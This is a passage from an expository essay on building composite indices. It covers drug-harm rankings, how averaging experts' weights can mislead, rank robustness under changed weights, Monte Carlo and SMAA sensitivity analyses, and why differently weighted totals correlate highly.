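Adding experts doesn't remove these distortions. They push most people in the same direction, so they don't cancel out in an average.

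### The rankings of drug harms

The best-known use of swing weighting is a ranking of drugs by harm. In an earlier study, from 2007, the British psychopharmacologist David Nutt and colleagues had experts score drugs on nine kinds of harm, without weighting some more than others. According to Imperial College London's *Alcohol most harmful drug based on multicriteria analysis*, critics objected to the nine criteria and to the lack of weights.

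In *Drug harms in the UK* (2010), Nutt, King and Phillips tried again with a fuller method. Members of the Independent Scientific Committee on Drugs, including two invited specialists, met for a day to score 20 drugs on 16 criteria. Nine criteria covered harm to users, such as death and dependence, and seven covered harm to others, such as crime and injury. Alcohol had the highest total, 72. ChemistryViews gives the top three drugs' totals and their scores for both kinds of harm, except alcohol's score for harm to users, which is its total minus its score for harm to others.

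| Drug | Harm to users, UK 2010 | Harm to others, UK 2010 | Total, UK 2010 | Total, US 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 26 | 46 | 72 | 73 |
| Heroin | 34 | 21 | 55 | 82 |
| Crack cocaine | 37 | 17 | 54 | 83 |

Alcohol ranked first because of the harm it does to others. For harm to users, it ranked behind crack, heroin and methamphetamine (32). Cutting the panel's weights on harm to others by more than about 62%, without changing the other weights, would put crack first.

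Panels elsewhere then repeated the exercise. A European panel in 2015 had the same top three drugs as the British one. Panels in Australia (2019) and New Zealand (2023) ranked alcohol and methamphetamine highest, and the New Zealand panel added criteria for spiritual damage and harm across generations.

The last column of the table comes from *US drug policy does not align with experts' rankings of drug harms* (Broman, 2026). Seventeen experts met at Ohio State University for two days in July 2024 to score 19 drugs on 18 criteria. Lawrence Phillips, who wrote the 2010 study with two others, ran the meeting.

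For each criterion, the panel gave the most harmful drug a score of 100 and scored the others in proportion, with 0 meaning no harm. On "drug-specific mortality", the risk of dying from a single use, fentanyl scored 100 and prescription opioids scored 50, meaning half the harm. If the experts still differed by no more than five points either way after debate, Phillips suggested taking the median. To set the weights, the panel compared how much a swing from 0 to 100 mattered on different criteria, first within groups of related criteria and then between groups. Drug-specific mortality and economic cost received the largest weights, 8.1% each, and environmental damage the smallest, 2.4%. Fentanyl's score of 100 for drug-specific mortality therefore added 8.1 points to its total.

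Fentanyl scored highest, at 90, followed by methamphetamine (84), crack, heroin and then alcohol. The order at the top was fairly robust, because the weight on drug-specific mortality could rise from 8.1% to 15% before the top four changed order.

Alcohol fell from first place in Britain to fifth in the United States while its score rose by a point. The two scores are on different scales, because each scale ends at the most harmful drug on that panel's list, and fentanyl wasn't on the British list. Adding a deadlier drug widens the range of harm that the scale for overdose deaths covers, so the other drugs should score lower on it and the criterion should get more weight.

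The criteria changed as well. The American panel added withdrawal and legal consequences, both as harms to users. Legal consequences were partly split off from an existing criterion, since the British panel had counted criminal records and imprisonment under "loss of tangibles". The American panel rated every drug except cannabis as more harmful to users than to others, whereas the British panel had rated alcohol as more harmful to others. Splitting a criterion could have contributed to that reversal, although the panel had a chance to correct for it when it compared whole groups of criteria. The country, the drug market and the panel members also differed, and we can't tell from the totals how much each of these mattered.

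Broman and colleagues cite correlations of 0.72 to 0.89 with the four earlier panels to support their results. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the panels shared a method and most of their criteria.

### The objection to a single harm score

In 2011, Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson argued in the journal *Addiction* that a ranking by harm is the wrong basis for deciding how strictly to control a drug. Two features of the American panel support their argument.

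The scores for harm to users combine the harm to each user with the number of users. A rare drug that kills many of its users can therefore score the same as a common drug that harms each user slightly, though the two may call for different laws. Some participants wanted separate criteria for harm per user and number of users, but Phillips explained that earlier panels had combined them.

The score also includes harm that the law itself causes. Prison and criminal records count as legal consequences, and police and prison budgets count towards economic cost. A drug's total might fall if the government legalised it, so a high total is not a straightforward argument for a ban.

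Nutt replied, in essence, that an imperfect ranking is better than none. Broman and colleagues offer a stronger defence, that the method separates facts from values. Evidence can inform the scores, while weighting is "exclusively a matter of judgment". They suggest a public consultation in which politicians, police and people who use drugs could give their own weights.

That defence is good enough for the claim in the study's title. US law puts controlled drugs in five schedules, with Schedule I the strictest, and the rank correlation between schedule and harm score was −0.26. The calculation treats alcohol, tobacco and e-cigarettes, which have no schedule, as if the law rated them harmless, but leaving them out only changes the correlation to −0.28, based on the printed scores. Hallucinogenic mushrooms are in Schedule I with a harm score of 3, and it's hard to think of a reasonable set of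 weights that would bring their score close to that of fentanyl, which is in Schedule II.

The scores are much less useful for deciding how to schedule a drug, because schedules also depend on whether the drug has an accepted medical use, and the panel didn't score benefits. Caulkins and colleagues were right about that use of the ranking, even if the existing schedules are hard to defend.

### What an average of experts hides

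The drug panels agreed on a shared set of weights through discussion, but builders who use budget allocation or AHP often average the experts' weights instead. Suppose one expert gives safety, law and economy weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The average is 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, which matches neither expert's view and can rank first an option that neither expert would choose.

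| | Safety | Law | Economy | Total, expert 1 | Total, expert 2 | Total, average weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 90 | 50 | 10 | 74 | 26 | 50 |
| Country B | 10 | 50 | 90 | 26 | 74 | 50 |
| Country C | 55 | 50 | 55 | 54 | 54 | 54 |

In a linear index, if every expert's weights rank one country above another, the average weights do too. But when two experts disagree about which country is best, the average of their weights can rank a third country first. A model that matched the index perfectly would then disagree with both experts about which country is best.

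Whether averaging is reasonable depends on why the experts differ. One expert may weight law heavily because they believe courts protect reporters better than bodyguards do, and evidence could change that belief. Another may know the same facts but care more about an editor's right to publish than about a newspaper's finances. Averaging factual estimates may give a result closer to the truth than most of the individual estimates, but averaging values gives a compromise that depends on who was invited. Broman and colleagues sent 45 invitations, partly through their own networks, and acknowledge that law enforcement or people who use drugs might have weighted the harms differently.

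Published weights seldom show whether the experts disagreed, or how. Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, built an index of how ready the world's languages are for AI tools. In their survey, 28 experts in multilingual language technology (five of them doctoral students at one university in Munich) ranked AI resources such as web text, and 20 experts in human–computer interaction and technology adoption ranked social and economic factors and digital infrastructure. The published tables give only one pooled ranking for each list, so every expert may have ranked the fifth-place factor fifth, or some may have ranked it high and others low.

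A ranking also doesn't show how much more the first factor matters than the second. Neither group compared AI resources with social conditions. The formula gives equal weight to the index's three main parts, so the experts' answers affect only the weights within each part.

### When experts can't state their own criteria

All the methods except choice experiments assume that experts can describe what they value. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested a similar assumption in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*. Nine experts scored business proposals on six dimensions, including technical validity and market size, then filled in a questionnaire about their background and how they assigned scores on each dimension.

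The researchers edited a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to try to reproduce each expert's scores. The edits used a few examples and the expert's background, with or without the stated criteria. Adding the criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, left it unchanged for one and raised it for one. In the worst case, accuracy dropped from 32% to 18%. Adding the criteria should have helped if they captured how the experts judged.

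Lin and colleagues suggest that expert judgement is partly tacit, and that experts may have rationalised their scores in the questionnaire, which they completed after scoring. Both explanations are plausible, but a small model might also be bad at applying written criteria. When experts scored some proposals again about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were the same, and the rest had moved by one point. These percentages could come from as few as eight scores, so the exact figure isn't very reliable. Still, if experts' scores change within three months, a model can't be expected to match them exactly.

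### Language models and elicited weights

Language models can also fill in an AHP matrix. Han, Benamara and Zaraté (2026), in *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models*, mention an earlier project in which GPT-4 acted as a group of "virtual experts" and made the comparisons. Such a group is easy to assemble, but its members all come from one model and share its errors, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among independent people.

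Han and colleagues had models go through the whole AHP procedure on legal questions and compared the results with answers from ten pairs of law students on master's courses. Each pair worked on two of five types of question, choosing criteria, comparing them and calculating weights. Although a specialist had trained the students, the researchers discarded 12 of the 20 resulting sets of judgements as invalid or inconsistent. This is a reason to doubt that AHP weights simply record what people think.

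GPT-4o-mini, the best of the four models, reached the same decision as the students on 80% of questions. The researchers also checked which models' criteria resembled the students', but they did not compare the weights. A model can reach the same answer with quite different weights, particularly on a yes-or-no question. The AHP procedure also did not reliably improve decisions. When the researchers scored the models against the answers in the original legal benchmark, instructions to use AHP raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 73% to 78% but lowered that of the other three, one of them from 68% to 53%. All four models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so stronger ones may well follow the steps better.

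One of the three tasks in *One for All* (Wang, Zhang and Mu, 2025) is to rate suppliers as good, fair, average or poor. The correct answers are ratings that the researchers calculated with a formula combining AHP weights and fuzzy scoring, a way of turning verbal grades into numbers. After fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task), the models reached about 95% accuracy across the three tasks, which the paper describes as human expert level.

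The weights give reason for doubt. The four main criteria (profit margin, delivery status, shipping mode and market) have weights of 56.50%, 26.22%, 11.75% and 5.53%, and the four shipping modes have the same four weights. AHP produces exactly these numbers when someone ranks any four items and enters 3 for neighbours, 5 for items two places apart and 7 for the first against the last. The consistency ratio is 0.04, so the matrix passes the usual test.

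That pattern appears twice and looks like a template, though someone may have reached it both times by thinking hard about suppliers. The resulting weight for standard shipping is ten times that for same-day shipping. A model that has learned to reproduce these ratings has learned the formula, which an expert on suppliers might reasonably disagree with.

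## How much rankings change when the weights change

Experts who disagree about weights can still agree about a ranking. Suppose country A scores 90 for safety and 40 for law, and country B scores 60 and 65. If safety has a weight of w and law has the rest, A leads when

90w + 40(1 − w) > 60w + 65(1 − w)

which simplifies to 55w > 25, or w above about 0.45. An expert who gives safety half the weight and one who gives it nine-tenths both put A first. Their disagreement would affect the order only if one of them went below 0.45.

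### Pairs that no weights can reverse

If B's score for law were 35 instead of 65, A would be ahead on both indicators and no weights could put B first. A would then dominate B, meaning that it would score at least as well on every indicator and better on at least one. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012) prove in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices* that a lead holds under every possible weighting only if the leader is not behind on any indicator. Otherwise, putting all the weight on an indicator where the other country is ahead would reverse the order.

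Dominance doesn't depend on the scales either. In the earlier example of life expectancy and schooling, moving the ends of a scale reversed the order of two countries, but only because each led on one indicator. A country that leads on both stays ahead wherever the builders set the ends of the scales. A model's agreement with the index on such a pair is no evidence for the index's weights, since any positive weights would give the same order.

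Few people would defend every possible weighting, though. Seth and McGillivray (2018), in *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness*, argue that putting all the weight on one indicator defeats the purpose of an index with several. They suggest first agreeing on the lowest and highest weight an indicator may have. A comparison is robust if the same country leads under all weightings within those limits (the admissible weights).

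Checking the corners of the set of admissible weightings is enough, even though the set is infinite. In a linear index, one country's lead over another changes at a constant rate as the weights move in a straight line, so a country that is ahead at both ends of the line is ahead everywhere between them. For two indicators, the corners are the lowest and highest values of w. For three indicators with limits of 1/6 and 1/2, the corners are the six ways of assigning the weights 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 to the indicators.

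In the section on aggregation rules, one country scores 20 for safety and 90 each for law and economy, while the other scores 60 on all three. With equal weights, the country with uneven scores leads by 6.7 points. Its lead is smallest at the corners where safety has its highest weight.

| Limits on each weight | Weights at the corners, in any order | Uneven country's smallest lead |
|---|---|---|
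| At least 1/6 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | −16.7 |
| From 1/6 to 1/2 | 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | −5 |
| At most 0.4 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | +2 |

Whether this comparison is robust therefore depends on whether a weight of 0.5 for safety is reasonable. Experts can sometimes agree on which of two countries ranks higher without agreeing on any numbers. If they agree only that safety is the least important of the three, its weight can't exceed 1/3, and the uneven country ranks higher under every weighting they could accept.

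### How far the weights can move

Foster and colleagues also measure how robust a comparison is, on a scale from 0 to 1. They take the leader's lead under the index's own weights and the largest lead the other country could have under any weights, then calculate

r = lead / (lead + largest reverse lead)

With equal weights, A leads B by 2.5 points in the first example. B's largest possible lead is 25 points, when law has all the weight, so r is 2.5/27.5, or about 0.09. A therefore stays ahead as long as equal weights make up at least 91% of the new mixture, whatever weighting makes up the rest. Mixing in 9% of a weighting that counts only law lowers safety's weight to about 0.45, the reversal point found above.

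They applied the measure to the HDI for 2004, when it was still an arithmetic mean. Three pairs of countries show why the size of a lead is a poor guide to how well it holds up when the weights change.

| Leader / other country | Health | Education | Living standard | Lead | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia / Sweden | 0.925 / 0.922 | 0.993 / 0.982 | 0.954 / 0.949 | 0.006 | 100% |
| Ireland / Canada | 0.882 / 0.919 | 0.990 / 0.970 | 0.995 / 0.959 | 0.006 | 14.3% |
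| Iceland / United States | 0.931 / 0.875 | 0.981 / 0.971 | 0.968 / 0.999 | 0.012 | 27.9% |

Australia leads Sweden by the same margin as Ireland leads Canada. Australia dominates Sweden, so no change in the weights would put Sweden ahead, but Canada passes Ireland once the weight on health exceeds about 0.43 and the other two indicators share the rest equally. Iceland's lead is twice as large as Australia's, yet a high enough weight on living standards would reverse it.

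Among all 177 countries, 69.7% of pairs had the same order under every weighting, and about 92% had an r of at least 25%. But among the top ten, only four of the 45 pairs had the same order under every weighting, and only 20 had an r of at least 25%. Japan's lead over the United States had an r of 0.7%, so raising one weight from 0.333 to about 0.338 could reverse it.

The figure for all countries is high because the HDI's components are strongly correlated. Foster, McGillivray and Seth, in *Composite Indices*, link the number of robust comparisons to Kendall's rank correlation. With two indicators and no ties, the share of pairs in which one country dominates the other is exactly (1 + Kendall's correlation)/2, because these are the pairs that both indicators put in the same order. With three or more indicators, all of them have to agree on the order.

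### Changing one choice, or all of them

These checks compare two countries at a time. To test a whole ranking, analysts often change one weight and see how the ranks change, as the American drug panel did when it raised the weight on drug-specific mortality. *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues, 2024) applies this test to the 2023 Global AI Index, in which the news company Tortoise Media ranks 62 countries by AI capacity. Raising the weight on infrastructure from 0.11 to 0.12 and lowering that on operating environment from 0.06 to 0.05 swapped the positions of Canada, in fifth place, and South Korea, in sixth.

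Changing one weight at a time can show that a ranking is fragile but not that it is stable, because the effects of small changes can add up. If a country leads by two points and each of two changes would cut its lead by 1.5, it keeps its place after either change alone but loses it after both.

Monte Carlo sampling varies several of an index's design choices at once. Analysts list the choices that could reasonably have been different, such as the weights, normalisation method, aggregation rule and indicators, and give each a range or a set of options. They then draw a combination at random, recalculate every country's score, and repeat this thousands of times. The uncertainty analysis shows how widely each country's results spread. The sensitivity analysis divides the variance of the results among the choices to show which weight or method contributes most. Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola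 set out this approach for composite indices in 2005, and Saisana, d'Hombres and Saltelli used it in 2011 to study how volatile university rankings are.

*State-of-the-Art Report on Current Methodologies and Practices for Composite Indicator Development* (Saisana and Tarantola, 2002) includes an early version of this analysis. It tested the eight-indicator Technology Achievement Index on 50 countries. Two surveys of 22 people each, using budget allocation and the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), produced 39 usable sets of weights. Saisana and Tarantola then drew 2,000 random sets of weights, keeping each indicator's weight between the 10th and 90th percentiles of its survey weights.

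Sweden scored higher than Norway under every set of weights that Saisana and Tarantola drew. It scored higher than the United States in about half of them, and the weights on two indicators, royalties and internet hosts, accounted for almost 50% of the variation in the gap between those two countries. Scores for Norway, Australia and New Zealand varied widely, which Saisana and Tarantola attribute to these countries having very high values on some indicators and very low values on others.

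Norway ranked fourth with equal weights but seventh by its median score in the 2,000 draws. South Korea, which was fourth by that median, beat Norway in more than 80% of the draws. The main reason was electricity use, which has a weight of 0.125 under equal weighting but had less in 35 of the 39 sets of weights. Equal weighting was therefore close to the edge of what the people surveyed would accept. The percentile range also excluded some dissenters, including one who gave electricity a weight of 0.418.

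### The share of weightings that give each rank

Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA) uses the same random draws of weightings from the admissible set. Analysts rank the countries under each weighting, then report the share of draws in which each country holds each rank and the share in which it ranks above each other country.

These shares are calculated over the weightings that somebody chose to include, so they change with that choice. A beats B in 55% of draws if w is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and in 73% if the range is 0.4 to 0.6. Neither figure is the probability that A has the freer press, though both are easy to misread that way.

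Corrente, Garcia-Bernabeu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust measurement of innovation performances in Europe*, applied SMAA to the European Innovation Scoreboard, using 27 indicators for 28 countries. They consulted three groups of three experts, one each from universities, industry and government. Each group said which criteria mattered more, and which pairs of criteria should count for more or less together than separately, without having to give numerical weights. The researchers then sampled many sets of weights that fitted each group's answers. These are some of the results for the university group.

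| Country | Best rank | Worst rank | Most frequent rank (share of draws) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1 | 2 | 1 (74%) |
| Denmark | 1 | 2 | 2 (74%) |
| Finland | 3 | 5 | 3 (65%) |
| Netherlands | 3 | 5 | 4 (63%) |
| Germany | 4 | 10 | 5 (36%) |
| Croatia | 23 | 26 | 26 (82%) |
| Bulgaria | 27 | 27 | 27 (100%) |
| Romania | 28 | 28 | 28 (100%) |

Sweden, Denmark and the Netherlands were in the top five for all three groups, and Bulgaria and Romania were always near the bottom. Finland was in the top five for the university and industry groups but not for the government group, which considered economic impacts most important. Finland is weak on impacts (most often 13th under the university group's preferences). Ireland, which is strong on them, made the top five only for the government group. Each group had only three people, so these results are weak evidence of what governments or universities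 in general think, but they show that when a country's scores are uneven, its rank can depend on whom the builders ask.

Campello and colleagues ran SMAA on the Tortoise index twice. The first run drew all seven weights from the same range. The United States, China and Singapore stayed in the top three, but Britain fell from fourth to seventh. The second run also used random weights but kept Tortoise's order of importance, from research at the top to government strategy at the bottom. Britain returned to fourth, and Canada slipped from fifth to seventh. Across the whole list, about 30% of pairs changed order in the first run and 26% in the second, so most of the movement was below the top ten.

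Drawing every weight from the same range makes the weights equal on average, so research averages 0.14 instead of Tortoise's 0.26, and government strategy averages 0.14 instead of 0.04. Britain's fall therefore comes largely from replacing Tortoise's weights with roughly equal ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how good Tortoise's weights were. There is some reason to doubt them, because Tortoise gave less weight to dimensions with incomplete data. Missing data is a good reason to distrust a dimension's score, but not to treat research as six times as important as government strategy.

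Campello and colleagues also recommend their own ranking, in which each random draw counts as a vote between every pair of countries. They call it more robust than Tortoise's because it is closer to the rankings in the draws. They built it from those draws, so it was almost bound to be closer. Their ranking is a reasonable summary for someone with no opinion about the weights, but it isn't evidence that the countries are in the right order.

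### The best rank a country can get

A government that dislikes its rank may suspect that different weights would improve it. *Rank-optimal weighting* (Lorenz, Brauer and Lorenz, 2016) describes a way to check, using a computer search for the weights that put a chosen country level with or ahead of as many others as possible. If several weightings do equally well, the search picks the one that gives the country the biggest lead over the next country down. The search covers all possible weights, whereas random sampling might miss a narrow set that suits the country.

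The OECD's Better Life Index covers 36 countries and 11 dimensions such as housing, health and safety. Visitors to the OECD's website can set each weight to a whole number from 0 to 5. In a search that used the same range of weights and the 2014 data, 19 of the 36 countries could come first.

| Country | Rank with equal weights | Best possible rank | Weights that achieve it (all others 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
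| Germany | 12 | 1 | Safety 5, education 3, income 2, environment 2, work–life balance 2, jobs 1 |
| Spain | 21 | 1 | Health 5, work–life balance 4 |
| Poland | 26 | 1 | Safety 4, education 2 |
| Mexico | 35 | 7 | Life satisfaction only |

Most of these weightings are hard to defend, so the result is weaker evidence against the index than it may seem. To put Poland first, a person would have to care about safety and education and not at all about health, income, jobs or housing. On average, the best weightings used only about three of the 11 dimensions. Lorenz and colleagues point out that the search could require a minimum weight for every dimension, but they don't specify what it should be. A minimum could reduce the number of countries able to come first, but could not increase it.

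The results showing which ranks a country can't reach are more useful, because they hold for any choice of weights. Seventeen countries can never come first. Austria can reach second place but no higher. Chile is fairly weak on every dimension, so no weights can lift it above 21st.

### Why the middle moves more

The Global Index on Responsible AI scores 135 countries on how well they govern AI with regard to human rights. It weights AI policy at 0.6, enabling conditions such as the rule of law at 0.3, and the work of civil society organisations at 0.1. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of the 2026 edition with 47 alternative rankings. Forty-two of them combine seven normalisation methods, three sets of weights (the index's own, equal and random) and two aggregation rules (arithmetic and geometric). The other five use only countries' ranks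 on each component.

Leaving out single indicators had little effect. Removing the most influential one, the share of low-carbon energy, moved countries by 34 places in total, or about a quarter of a place each on average. The larger choices mattered much more. Even among the rankings that used linear normalisation and arithmetic means, about a third of countries shifted by more than ten places.

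| Country | Published rank | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 1 |
| Germany | 6 | 6–8 |
| China | 42 | 40–72 |
| Ukraine | 44 | 26–49 |
| South Africa | 77 | 48–79 |
| South Sudan | 135 | 135 |

These ranges probably understate the uncertainty. They exclude each country's highest and lowest ranks, and they come from 15 linear models, so they omit the geometric mean, which changed the ranking most in the audit. Adeleke and colleagues explain that the linear models fit the method they chose. That is a fair way to examine the index on its own terms, but a reader who thinks a good policy score shouldn't make up for a complete lack of civil society involvement would also want the geometric results.

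The top and bottom of this ranking are steadier than the middle, as in the innovation scoreboard. A country at the top usually scores well on nearly everything, so changing the weights lowers its total little, and it can only move down. Countries in the middle often have similar totals but different strengths, so a small change in the weights can move one of them past many others.

The HDI's top ten countries were an exception. Their ranks were sensitive to the weights because their scores were all within 0.018 points of one another and their order differed from one component to the next. A country's rank is stable when its score is far from those of the countries ranked next to it, or when it leads them on every indicator. The top and bottom places in most indices meet at least one of these conditions, but a reader should check the scores before assuming so.

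### Narrow tests and wrong indicators

*The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026) scores 31 jurisdictions (30 countries and the European Union) on how prepared they are for the possibility that AI systems could have feelings. Two of its six categories have weights of 20% each, and the other four have weights of 15% each. The ranking barely changed when Rost made the weights equal, and its rank correlation with the original order was 0.995. Geometric aggregation gave a correlation of 0.982, and the largest move was five places, by Italy.

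Some of this stability is real, because jurisdictions that do well in one category tend to do well in the others. Correlations between the six categories range from 0.42 to 0.88. But equal weighting was a very mild test, since it changed no weight by more than 3.4 percentage points. In a harsher test, Rost gave research and adaptive capacity 30% each and the other four 10% each. The rank correlation was still 0.957. Britain and the EU stayed at the top, and Russia and Turkey stayed at the bottom.

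Even when a figure as high as 0.957 suggests that the ranking is robust, one country's rank can change a lot. The Netherlands scores 65 for research and 70 for adaptive capacity, but only 8 for institutional engagement and 15 for policy. When ranks are calculated from the printed category scores, the harsher weights move it from 19th place to eighth. Ten jurisdictions also changed category on Rost's five-step scale, which runs from "unprepared" to "well prepared".

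Uncertainty in the scores is a bigger problem for this index than the choice of weights, and a test that varies only the weights can't detect it. Language models produced the initial scores, which Rost and advisers then reviewed. Among the 15 jurisdictions with at least three rounds of scoring, the standard deviation between rounds averaged 4.39 points, while neighbours in the final ranking are only about 1.2 points apart on average. The Netherlands' score ranged from 30.4 to 50.3, and the higher figure would have put it ahead of Britain's published 49. Rost sensibly advises readers to rely on the broad categories and treat the order within them as only indicative.

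Testing different weights cannot detect a bad choice of indicators. An index with only one indicator is perfectly stable because it has no weights to change. A press freedom index could also be stable if it combined the number of newspapers, broadcasters and employed journalists in each country. All three rise with population, so large countries would lead on every indicator and the ranking would hardly change under any weights. But the index would measure the size of the media industry rather than press freedom. Adding a relevant indicator, such as the number of journalists in prison, would improve the index even though it would make the ranking less stable.

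Builders can also make almost any ranking look robust by testing only weights close to their own. Seth and McGillivray's limits help only if people agree on them, and choosing the limits is a value judgement, just like choosing the weights. Publishing the weights at which important comparisons reverse would be more informative. For example, "The uneven country leads unless safety has a weight above 0.43" is true whatever range the builders chose, and readers can decide whether safety deserves that much weight.

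## What a high correlation with the index shows, and which tests show more

If an index's ranking hardly depends on its weights, a model can weight the indicators quite differently from the experts and still rank most countries as they do. The model's correlation with the index depends heavily on the data, especially on how strongly the indicators correlate with one another.

### The right scores with the wrong weights

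Suppose a model knows every country's exact score on each indicator but adds them up using its own weights, v1 to vK, instead of the index's weights, w1 to wK. The indicators are standardised, so each has a variance of 1. The correlation between indicators i and j is rij, and R is the matrix of these correlations.

To get the covariance between the two totals, pair each indicator in the model's total with each indicator in the index, multiply vi by rij and by wj, and add up the products. In matrix notation this sum is v'Rw. With the index's weights in both places it becomes w'Rw, the variance of the index, and v'Rv is likewise the variance of the model's totals. Correlation is covariance divided by the two standard deviations, so

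corr = v'Rw / √(v'Rv × w'Rw)

If an index gives each of five indicators a weight of 0.2, as RSF does, and a model gives 0.6 to safety and 0.1 to each of the other four, one point of safety counts as much as six points of law in the model's score but only one in the index. Let w be the index's weights, v the model's weights and R the correlation matrix of the indicators. If every pair of indicators correlates at 0.7, v'Rw and w'Rw are both 0.76 and v'Rv is 0.82, so the model's score correlates with the index at 0.76/√(0.82 × 0.76), or about 0.96. If the indicators are uncorrelated, and the model's knowledge and weights stay the same, the three sums are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, and the correlation falls to about 0.71.

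| Correlation between indicators | Model with 0.6 on safety | Model that counts only safety | Model with only a general impression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| 0.7 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The last column is for a model that has no indicator scores. Suppose the indicators correlate only because one underlying quality, such as the openness of a country's government, affects them all equally, and the model uses only that quality. If every pair of indicators has a correlation of r, the model's correlation with the index is √(5r/(1 + 4r)). When r is 0.7, this equals, to two decimals, the correlation for the model that uses every score but overweights safety. A high correlation may therefore show only that a model tracks what the indicators have in common.

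The indicators may correlate because of something other than what the index is meant to measure. *A Measurement Model Approach to the Construction of Simple Linear Composite Measures* (Connolly, 1979) gives the example of two measures that correlate at 0.707. If they share only the quality of interest, their average correlates with it at about 0.91. But the 0.707 could also come entirely from something irrelevant that affects both measures, in which case their average is useless as a measure of that quality. For countries, wealth is an obvious possibility. If rich countries tend to score well on all five indicators, a model that judged press freedom by wealth alone could look well informed.

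### The argument that weights hardly matter

Psychologists have known since the 1930s that different weights can give similar totals. Many welcomed this because they wanted to predict outcomes such as students' grades from several test scores, and rough weights are much easier to obtain than exact ones.

The mathematical result comes from Wilks (1938), in *Weighting systems for linear functions of correlated variables*. It shows that with enough positively correlated variables, almost any two sets of positive weights give highly correlated totals. Rozeboom (1979), in *Sensitivity of a Linear Composite of Predictor Items to Differential Item Weighting*, derives a useful approximation for the correlation between an equally weighted total and a differently weighted one:

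corr² ≈ 1/(1 + c²(1 − α))

Here c is the standard deviation of the unequal weights divided by their mean, and α measures how closely the indicators move together. For K standardised indicators with an average correlation of r, α equals Kr/(1 + (K − 1)r), which approaches 1 as K grows. A model that ignores half the indicators and weights the rest equally has a c of 1. If r is 0.3, its correlation with an equally weighted index is about 0.85 with four indicators and 0.95 with 20.

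Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan tested the idea on real predictions in 1974. For each dataset, they made 10,000 formulas with random weights, fixing only whether each variable raised or lowered the prediction. The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome for five tasks, as reported in Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). The second column of figures uses weights that researchers inferred from each judge's predictions.

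| Task | Human judges | Judges' inferred weights | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by faculty | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
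| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

Random weights did about as well as the judges' own weights, and equal weights beat both every time. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing which information to consider but bad at combining it.

*Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models: It Don't Make No Nevermind* (Wainer, 1976) went further, with an "equal weights theorem". Suppose k uncorrelated, standardised variables predict an outcome, and their correct weights are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75. According to the theorem, replacing every weight with 0.5 loses less than k/96 of the outcome's variance on average. The correct figure is k/48, because numbers spread evenly over an interval of length 0.5 have a variance of 0.5²/12. Connolly credits a 1978 paper by Laughlin with pointing out the error.

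More seriously, Rozeboom found that the theorem's conditions can't hold for more than three variables. Uncorrelated variables explain a share of the outcome equal to the sum of their squared weights. If the weights average 0.5 and aren't all equal, their squares average more than 0.25, so four variables would explain more than 100% of the outcome.

Wainer's practical advice doesn't depend on the theorem and is often good, but the variables must all point in the right direction and correlate positively with one another. Wainer also addresses it to people "interested solely in prediction". Someone predicting grades can check two sets of weights against the grades and use either if they predict equally well. An index of press freedom has no later outcome to check against. Its weights are part of how it defines press freedom, so two sets of weights can produce similar totals and still reflect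 different views of what a free press is.

### Where the argument fails

Even when the average correlation between indicators is positive, the effect of changing the weights depends on which weights change. Suppose an index weights four indicators equally. Law and political context correlate at 0.9, as do safety and economic context, but indicators from different pairs are uncorrelated. The average correlation is then 0.3, and Rozeboom's approximation gives a correlation of 0.85 between the index and a model that leaves out half the indicators. If the model leaves out law and safety, the actual correlation is 0.97, because each omitted indicator is strongly correlated with one that remains. If it leaves out law and political context, the correlation is 0.71.

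Two sets of scores can also correlate highly and still disagree about many individual countries. If both follow a normal distribution and correlate at r, they rank a share arccos(r)/π of all pairs in opposite orders. At 0.96 that is about 9%, or more than 1,400 of the 16,110 pairs in a ranking of 180 countries. *In Top-Down Decisions, Weighting Variables does Not Matter* (1998) argues that weights are unimportant when people select from the top of a list, because the order stays almost constant. This holds for the list as a whole, but a single country can still move a long way, as the Netherlands did in the Sentience Readiness Index.

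Countries with uneven scores are affected most. In the earlier example, the model puts 0.6 on safety and the correlations are 0.7. If each indicator has the same mean and a standard deviation of 20 points, the gap between the model's total and the index has a standard deviation of about five points and exceeds ten points for roughly 4% of countries. For example, a country with 45 for safety and 70 for everything else gets 65 from the index and 55 from the model.

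Dawes's favourite success story shows another limit. In the 1970s the Denver police wanted a bullet that was better at stopping an attacker, and critics feared it would cause worse injuries. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman had ballistics experts rate the available bullets for stopping power, injury and danger to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman weighted the three equally and found a bullet that everyone accepted. Dawes adds that any weights would have picked one of the same eight bullets, because every other bullet was worse than some rival on stopping power or harm and no better on the other.

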